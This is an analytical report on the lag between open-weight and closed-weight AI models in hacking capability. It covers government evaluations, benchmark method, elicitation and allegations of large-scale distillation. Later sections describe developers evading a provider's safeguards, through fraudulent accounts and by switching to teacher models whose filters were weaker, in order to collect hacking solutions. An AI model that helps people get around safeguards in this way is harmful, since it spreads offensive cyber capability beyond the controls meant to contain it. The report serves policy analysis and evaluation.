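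Another security company, Vidoc, let the models narrow the search themselves. In its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, each model divided a file into sections, then examined them one at a time. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw every time, as well as a flaw in the cryptography library Botan, and both partly succeeded on two other examples. Semgrep and Vidoc marked their results differently, but Opus 4.6 still made a striking improvement on the OpenBSD flaw, going from 0 of 8 to 3 of 3 when the workflow changed. Vidoc did choose the file, so the test still benefited somewhat from hindsight.

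Fort replied to his critics in *System Over Model* by building a simple scanner that has a cheap model examine every file in a codebase and then review its own findings. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models each found the flaw in at least one of three runs, and together they made only one mistake on the corrected version. Fort then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's smallest model. The scanner flagged hundreds of possible flaws. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising more closely, with help from stronger coding assistants, and several were real flaws that nobody had reported. The scans and experiments together cost less than $100.

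This is much better evidence than the first experiment because nobody knew the answers beforehand, but it still leaves gaps. A critic in the discussion of *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* noted that the follow-up recovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw, not the OpenBSD one. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first, but a second run gave a different result.

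All three companies sell security tools, and each drew a conclusion that favours its own product. Their data still show fairly clearly that, by April, cheap models could find some of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, provided that somebody organised the search and sorted through the false alarms. Mythos Preview had also turned the FreeBSD flaw into a working attack, which none of the three teams did. AISLE says it does not claim to match Mythos on generating exploits.

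Epoch AI used other evidence and reached a similar view, that Mythos Preview is a large advance in exploiting flaws but earlier models were already very good at finding them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Anyone who says other models "can do what Mythos does" needs to specify whether they mean finding flaws or exploiting them.

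### When the tester doesn't get the best out of a model

A model's score depends partly on how well testers tune their prompts and tools to it. AISI made no special effort to do this for open-weight models, and says its set-up probably understates them slightly. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long task, in which case better software around the model might have helped it get further. The choice of tasks also affects the result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, while on AISI's cyber ranges it was level with the older Opus 4.5.

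The K3 assessment had further limits. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested two newer open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on ExploitBench. Both usually stopped long before their budget ran out, often after concluding that the next step was impossible. The researchers prompted them to continue and periodically restarted them from a summary of their work that presented such conclusions as unproven. On the 21 tasks that Mythos Preview had completed, this method raised MiMo's score from 32.4% to 67.0% and DeepSeek's from 25.3% to 51.8%. Neither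 model had achieved full code execution on any of these tasks with the original stopping rule. With the new method, MiMo did so on five and DeepSeek on two.

Lee and Brumley argued in May that weaker models failed because of limits in their reasoning, since they tended to stall with plenty of budget left. Kang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, because both models they tested also stopped early and got further when the researchers kept them going. Kang and colleagues did not test K3, so nobody knows whether the same treatment would have raised its score above zero. The 7% upper bound applies only to K3 as the institutes ran it, not to what a more persistent user could get from it.

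MiMo's 67.0% is also higher than the 58.6% that the researchers calculated for GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that MiMo is the better model, because MiMo had up to 2,000 turns and GPT-5.5 had 300. GPT-5.5 might well have improved with the same help. Mythos Preview scored 91.1% on these tasks in 300 turns, though the researchers had picked the tasks because Mythos Preview could do them. Comparing MiMo with and without the new method is much fairer, since both versions had the same 2,000-turn limit.

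### When the test has leaked into training

A model may also do well because it has seen the answers. The flaws in ExploitBench and their patches are public, and security researchers have published ways to exploit some of the flaws. Lee and Brumley guard against copying by changing the layout of memory each time they check an exploit, so an attack that relies on a fixed address fails. They caught 429 submissions containing fixed addresses, and none earned credit for using them. The models seemed to draw on general techniques from their training, as a human expert would, but Lee and Brumley don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

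They also published the full records of their runs with publicly available models, and K3 came out two months later. If any of those records were used in K3's training, its 32% is too high and the true gap with the leading models was wider. Weak elicitation would make the 32% too low, and the published results don't show which effect was larger.

One safeguard is to use only tasks that are newer than the models' training data. Cheng and colleagues did this with a benchmark on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. They used thefts that came to light after 1 January 2026, later than any tested model's training data. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit every contract. The date restriction left 12 cases, compared with 405 in the original benchmark, and those 12 will stop being a fair test once a developer trains a model on data from 2026.

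## How far behind are open-weight models, and how is the gap measured?

The usual way to measure the lag is to take a new open-weight model, find the earliest closed-weight model that did about as well, and subtract one release date from the other. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. If it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, the lag is a little over four months.

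A gap measured in months is easier to interpret than a difference in test scores, and it gives a rough idea of how long a restriction on a closed-weight model can last before people can download a substitute. But the figure can change by several months depending on which tasks the tester picks and how closely an open-weight model must match the closed one to count as having caught up.

A measured lag also goes out of date, because the lag is shortest on the day an open-weight model comes out and grows until a better one is released. If no open-weight model better than GLM-5.2 came out for two months, the best one would still be at the level of Opus 4.6, which by then would be more than six months old.

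Another approach is to measure how long open-weight models take to match what a closed-weight model has achieved. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a forum post from late 2025, does this for a single benchmark, WeirdML. For each level of accuracy, it gives the date when a closed-weight model first got there and the date when an open-weight model followed. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know about a particular capability. But no open-weight model has reached some of the levels yet, so an average over the completed cases leaves these out, and they may turn out to take the longest to match.

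### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's July estimate of four to seven months comes from testing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks and cyber ranges. Each of the 70 short tasks requires a specific skill, such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. AISI sorts them by the experience a human would need. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security background, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The small number of cyber ranges included "The Last Ones", which each model attempted ten times.

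| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2026 | April 2026 |
| Closed-weight match on the short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) |
| Lag on the short tasks | 4 months | 5 months |
| Closed-weight match on "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) |
| Lag on "The Last Ones" | Just under 7 months | More than 7 months |
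| Cost of a 100-million-token range run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost per short task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, although the top level had only eight tasks. On the range, it was almost three months further behind. A model can evidently be good at individual hacking skills and still struggle to combine them over a long attack. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. But ranges are closer to what a real attacker would do, so the seven-month gap on the range is probably more relevant than the four-month gap on short tasks to anyone worried about models attacking networks by themselves.

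V4-Pro did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. So its lag on that test was longer than AISI's published estimate of four to seven months. That estimate describes GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time.

AISI says this gap is narrower than the six to ten months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The two ranges overlap between six and seven months, and the later one is based on very few models, so the gap may have narrowed less than it appears.

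Measures of lag also don't account for price. On the short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. A full-length range run with either Opus model cost about $85, which would pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro. A user who cares about cost is therefore better off with V4-Pro for any task it can do reliably. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

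The biggest limitation of the July study is that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only models from February 2026 or earlier. The large jumps in hacking ability came in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat them. Even if open-weight models take four months to match an ordinary improvement, they might take much longer to match jumps this large.

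### Combining many tests into one score

Different tests give different lags, so evaluators often combine them. CAISI does this with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams. If many students answer many of the same questions, a statistician can jointly estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty. A student who answers hard questions correctly gets a higher rating, and a question that only able students answer correctly counts as hard.

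In CAISI's version, the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A model with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

The odds of success, *p* / (1 − *p*), are then e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on their difference in ability, because the task's difficulty cancels out. CAISI stretches the scale so that a difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by 10, and a difference of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400).

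A large gap in ability can look small on an easy test. Suppose one model is 400 points below another, which makes its odds of success a tenth of the stronger model's. On a task where the stronger model succeeds half the time, its odds are 1, the weaker model's are 0.1, and the weaker model succeeds about 9% of the time. On a task easy enough for the stronger model to succeed 99% of the time, the odds are 99 and 9.9, and the weaker model succeeds about 91% of the time.

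CAISI (2026) used this method on V4-Pro, with benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. The 460-point gap between V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 14, so on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4-Pro should succeed about 7% of the time. The closed-weight model closest in score to V4-Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

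The method can place models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. Its main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score. In CAISI's July results, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored 70.5% and 65.6% on a set of hacking puzzles, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was well ahead, with 57.2% to GPT-5.5's 40.7%. A single score per model can't reproduce both results. CAISI partly addresses this by calculating a separate cyber scale. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, on the overall scale and with Opus 4.6 on the cyber scale, which put it six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber.

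A combined score also depends on which tests go into it. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the choice of tests was enough to change the measured lag from eight months to two. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4-Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing any results, and the list included some that developers couldn't have trained on. One was PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44% on it, and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. The gap was smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public test of software engineering, where V4-Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%.

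DeepSeek isn't unusual in this. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it clearly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the company's new model scores 65.7% on a coding benchmark, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Taken alone, that result would suggest almost no lag. Developers' own figures are fine as evidence of what a model can do on those tests, but a poor basis for estimating a lag.

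### When does an open-weight model count as caught up?

Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day rather than once per model. It uses its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, much as CAISI's scale does. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months.

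To decide whether one model is "significantly better" than another, Epoch AI draws a new set of benchmark results at random from the real ones, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates every model's score. It repeats this many times. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations.

That rule is generous, since an open-weight model can pass even if it is probably the worse of the two. If Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's score to be higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six. The generous rule also makes the lag look shorter when the data are poorer, because less certain scores make it harder to show that any closed-weight model was significantly better. The same problem affects any study that calls two models comparable because it found no clear difference between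 them.

The measured gap also depends on the date it is counted from. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (August 2025, 150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025, 153.5). Going by these three scores alone, K2.6 came out more than eight months after the model it matched, but only five months after a better one. AISI and CAISI count from the release of the matched model. Epoch AI counts from the last day before a better model was released, so it will tend to report shorter lags from the same results.

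Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate of the gap may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving scores on the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their most capable models, so outsiders can't test and score them.

Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking, the Cyber ECI. As of 16 October 2026, its top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3's score matched the closed-weight frontier of six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's July range and close to GLM-5.2's result on "The Last Ones".

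A model that far behind can still do serious damage. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, a week after Epoch AI published its cyber estimate. AISI's December comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, on three new cyber ranges, was the first good test of whether open-weight models could keep up after April's jumps.

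In the tests described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026), both models used the same software and hacking tools, had no internet access, and could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off and Kimi as Moonshot offered it to customers.

One of the ranges, Doing Life, is a small corporate network with better security than "The Last Ones". Every machine runs antivirus software, and weaker login methods don't work. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps. In a harder version, Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no passwords, and its only way in is a deliberately vulnerable website. The most difficult range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its designers reviewed it to make sure there was no known way to break in.

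| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, complete attacks | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average step reached | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 (best attempt reached step 21 of 23) |
| Zero Energy, complete attacks | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Kimi's slight lead is meaningless with so few attempts. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and for two in ten it runs from about 3% to 56%. Either model could be considerably better than the other. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40% and Kimi's were only 20%, Kimi would still do at least as well as Mythos 5 in about 22% of tests with ten attempts each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, AISI would need about 80 attempts per model. Martin reports a cost of about $42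 for each of Kimi's successful attacks. Based on that figure, Kimi's 80 attempts might cost a few thousand dollars, so the small samples probably have more to do with time and staff than with computing costs.

The average step reached is better evidence because it also counts the failed attempts. On that measure, the two models were one step apart. Their average progress on Doing Life Advanced was also similar, although that range is a variant of the same network and so isn't really an independent test. "Comparable" seems a fair description, as long as it isn't taken to mean "equal". Faisal notes that AISI does not rule out modest differences. AISI also didn't test the models on developing exploits, where K3 had looked weakest in July and Mythos Preview had been strongest.

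Zero Energy shows that both models have limits, but not that those limits are the same, since two models that always fail could be far apart in ability. Even a model with a 22% chance of success would fail all 12 attempts about one time in twenty. Martin reports that two newer closed-weight models from OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed the range. The frontier had therefore moved well past its June level by the time AISI showed that an open-weight model had reached that level.

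Kimi did this well even though Moonshot, when it announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, said it had deliberately reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Either the reduction was small or the model had been even stronger before it. If people with the weights can restore some of the lost ability through training, AISI's results understate what they could do with Kimi.

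### Which dates to subtract

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own service four and a half months later, on about 24 October. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, nearly five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held" since July, and using one date or the other makes little difference to that conclusion.

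The choice of date matters more for what a restriction could have achieved. Customers could probably get the capability from October, because the hosted version of Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, but Moonshot could still have withdrawn it until it released the weights in November.

The starting date is less certain than either. The lag is measured from the earliest closed-weight model at the same level, and that may not be Mythos 5. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on these ranges, Kimi's lag was closer to six months. But if Kimi is a little better than Mythos 5, it may match a closed-weight model from the summer, which would make the lag shorter.

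Officials also have to allow for the delay before a comparison is published. AISI published its comparison on 8 December, six months after the release of Mythos 5 and about a month after the weights were due. A government that waited for a published test before reconsidering a restriction would have kept restricting Mythos 5 for about a month after anyone could download a similar model.

Not everyone who can download an open-weight model has the hardware to run it. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, just holding it in memory takes 2.8 terabytes, or about 20 of the high-end Nvidia H200 chips that CAISI used to test V4-Pro. Models small enough for consumer hardware take longer to reach the same level. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the frontier within a year on general benchmarks,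 rather than on hacking tests.

Martin quotes an assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the capabilities of today's best closed-weight models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027". If the lag stays at four to seven months, the closed-weight models of December 2026 will have open-weight equivalents between April and July 2027. This is an extrapolation from a handful of models, and it could prove wrong if one developer stopped publishing weights.

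### The gap outside cyber

Estimates of the general lag are similar to those for hacking, but they differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at three months. Its average for early 2026 is four months, while AISI's figures for cyber fell over roughly the same time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, uses external data to put the general lag at four to eight months and says the gap had narrowed over the previous two years. Differences in method could easily account for changes of a month or so.

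The lag also varies between fields. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%, and it was slightly ahead on one of two mathematics tests. The variation is partly due to some tests being easy, but open-weight models do seem to have been weakest at long practical tasks. They also lag in visual reasoning. In September 2026, Epoch AI found them about seven months behind on a test that uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture.

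The evidence on this gap is thinnest in biology, where governments worry about misuse at least as much as they do in cyber. AISI has tested models extensively in biology and reports that the best ones overtook PhD-level biologists on its open-ended questions in 2024. It also reports that people without a scientific background were much more likely to write a workable laboratory protocol with AI than with the internet alone. But these findings are about frontier models in general and don't show when open-weight models reached the same level.

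General science benchmarks mix some biology with physics and chemistry. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. Both scores are too close to the ceiling to separate the models. On the harder FrontierScience, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview scored 83.0%. Neither test involves planning or troubleshooting real laboratory work.

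CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and found that it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. But this was a test of safeguards. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, and did not check whether the answers were correct.

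## How does a capability reach other developers, and how fast?

A measured lag shows how long one developer took to catch up with another, but not how it caught up, which a government needs to know if it wants to slow the process. For example, barring foreigners from a hosted model makes it harder for a foreign company to train on that model's answers, but it won't stop a company from reaching the same level through its own research.

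### Independent development

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared within weeks of each other in April 2026, are the best-documented case of two developers separately reaching a similar level. AISI first compared them on short hacking tasks and two cyber ranges. On the hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, succeeded 52.4% of the time. On one range, "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. Neither completed the other, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

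AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview did better, completing "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would still occur more than a third of the time. The paper also reports that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. That result is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic was ahead, and so is Mythos Preview's large lead over GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. So Anthropic and OpenAI were about level on short tasks and perhaps on attacking networks, but Anthropic had a clear lead in developing exploits.

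OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners and GPT-5.5 came out so soon afterwards. According to The Decoder's summary, AISI's explanation is that hacking ability emerges as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If that is right, any developer that catches up in those areas will probably get the hacking ability too, even if it doesn't want it. Moonshot says it deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's offensive skills, but the model still did about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges.

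### Research papers and staff

Developers who work independently still learn from each other, and they used to do so mainly through publications. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. They thought that by then improvements in training efficiency were spreading mainly through employees switching companies.

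An engineer who changes jobs can't lawfully take the old employer's code, but will remember which methods worked and which didn't. Nobody has a good measure of how much this speeds up rivals. It presumably helps companies that hire from the same pool of engineers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, more than a company in Beijing.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is controversial when a company secretly uses a competitor's model as the teacher, against the competitor's terms of service.

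In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that the company traced the accounts through IP addresses and request details, and that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

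In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting about 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, put the count for Alibaba at more than 150 million.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
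|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |

Anthropic also accused a seventh company, SenseTime, of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The September counts cover very different lengths of time, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Not every exchange is training data. Z.ai used many of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba had Claude help build the software it uses to develop models. Alibaba's use isn't distillation, but it could also help a rival catch up.

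In September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory making similar accusations against six Chinese companies. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. They also alleged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, according to Caixin Global (2026).

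In July, a week after the release of Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the more specific accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5. He accepted that distillation has legitimate uses but objected to "large-scale, covert" copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

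Xian left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was also available. Even with those days, the time was far too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch. It might have been enough for a last round of training on Fable's answers, so Xian's reply doesn't rule out distillation. But Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios's claim. It mentions an attempt to distill Fable only in Z.ai's case, and Anthropic accuses Moonshot of collecting answers mostly from the older Opus models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Bloomberg that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied GPT.

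The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the Commerce Ministry said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored the very short interval between Chinese and American releases. It also called them a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. That may well be true, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies used fake accounts, which the ministry didn't address.

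The companies have said little. The three accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper instead quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic had not yet accused. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

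Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the student models improved. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gave no figures. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for tighter controls on their chip supply. On the evidence so far, it seems likely that several Chinese developers trained on Claude's answers at scale, but it is quite unclear how far behind they would be if they hadn't.

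### Do copied models inherit the hacking ability?

Kimi K3 was much stronger at some kinds of work than at others. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred it to Fable 5 and every other leading American model for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). But it was far behind the leading American models at developing exploits.

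The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little exploit development. A student model trained on those answers would therefore learn to program without learning much about developing exploits. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their tests, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

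This fits K3's results, but so do other explanations. A developer that never used Claude but concentrated on everyday programming would produce much the same pattern. K3 also trailed the best models in general use. Moonshot admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

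By contrast, Anthropic's own research found that distillation can help a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic has an interest in presenting distillation as dangerous, and it again published no numbers. Still, the finding is consistent with AISI's view that hacking ability comes largely from general ability.

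Distillers can also target hacking skills directly, as Anthropic says Z.ai did before releasing GLM-5.3. Z.ai's researchers built a set of hacking challenges and tried to collect Fable's solutions, but Fable's safeguards made the results unusable, and the researchers gave up on it. They switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, whose safeguards they judged weaker. GLM-5.3 was later the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Strong safeguards can evidently protect a model from this kind of copying, but a distiller needs only one capable model with weaker safeguards.

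K3's weakness in attacking networks also didn't last, since K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 three months later. AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on exploit development, so part of that gap may remain. The Decoder's argument is a reasonable guess about one model in July, but relying on it for the next model would be risky.

### Published and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model and build on it without paying to train it from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and any company with K3's weights and enough chips could try the same. It could also distil from its own copy of K3 without needing real or fake accounts to query the model.

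Theft has similar effects, except that only the thief benefits. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups might try to steal the weights of highly capable models. A successful thief would have the full capability immediately, without any classifiers that the developer runs alongside the model. If the thief kept quiet, the copy would not appear in studies of the lag.

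Thieves may also take know-how. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such know-how can make a company's own training faster or cheaper, but the company still has to do the training.

### Falling training costs

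Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, so more developers can afford to do it. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues give both figures. They attribute falling costs to better algorithms, which need less computing power, and better chips, which make it cheaper.

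If the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a developer needs only

2^(−*t*/*h*)

of the original amount. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate of nine months for *h*, based on image recognition between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer would need 63% of the original computing power after six months, 40% after a year and 16% after two years. They also report that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about every two years. Over two years, that would halve the remaining cost again, to about 8% of the original, which is close to what Mosaic claimed for GPT-3. The rate for today's language models could be quite different, and may well be faster.

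By the same formula, a developer with 1/*R* of the leader's computing power can match the leader's old model after *h* × log₂ *R* months. If *h* is still nine months, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has to wait 30 months. But the best open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind on hacking. To catch up that fast through better algorithms alone, their developers would need 58% to 73% of the leader's computing power.

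If they have much less than that, either *h* is now far below nine months or they are getting help from somewhere else, such as distillation. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up in six months through efficiency alone only if *h* were under two months. This calculation is rough because it treats computing power as the only difference between the companies, but it suggests that more efficient training explains the spread of a capability over several years better than it explains a lag of a few months.

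Cheaper training also helps the leaders. Pilz and colleagues describe an "access effect", in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, and a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys more performance. An improvement that lets a small company reach last year's frontier also lets a large one advance the frontier. Large companies have also been raising their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3. So a capability can spread widely while its first developer stays ahead or even extends its lead.

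The exception is a task where performance can get close to perfect. Computers passed 99% accuracy at reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders had almost no room to improve while everyone else caught up. Breaking into a small, badly defended network may turn out to be a similar task. Once several models can do it nearly every time, a better model will have an advantage only against harder targets.

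The leader's further progress does little by itself to keep an older capability from attackers, because that capability still gets cheaper. Newer models can help if defenders use them to fix weaknesses first. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, but warn that attackers in biotechnology may have too large an advantage for better models to protect anyone.

### Will the lag stay the same?

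Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lag. Anthropic argues that they limit both ordinary training and distillation, since distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. Quartz (2026) reports that Kratsios has accused Moonshot of acquiring restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. If he is right, the lag measured this year reflects imperfectly enforced controls, and better enforcement might have delayed K3.

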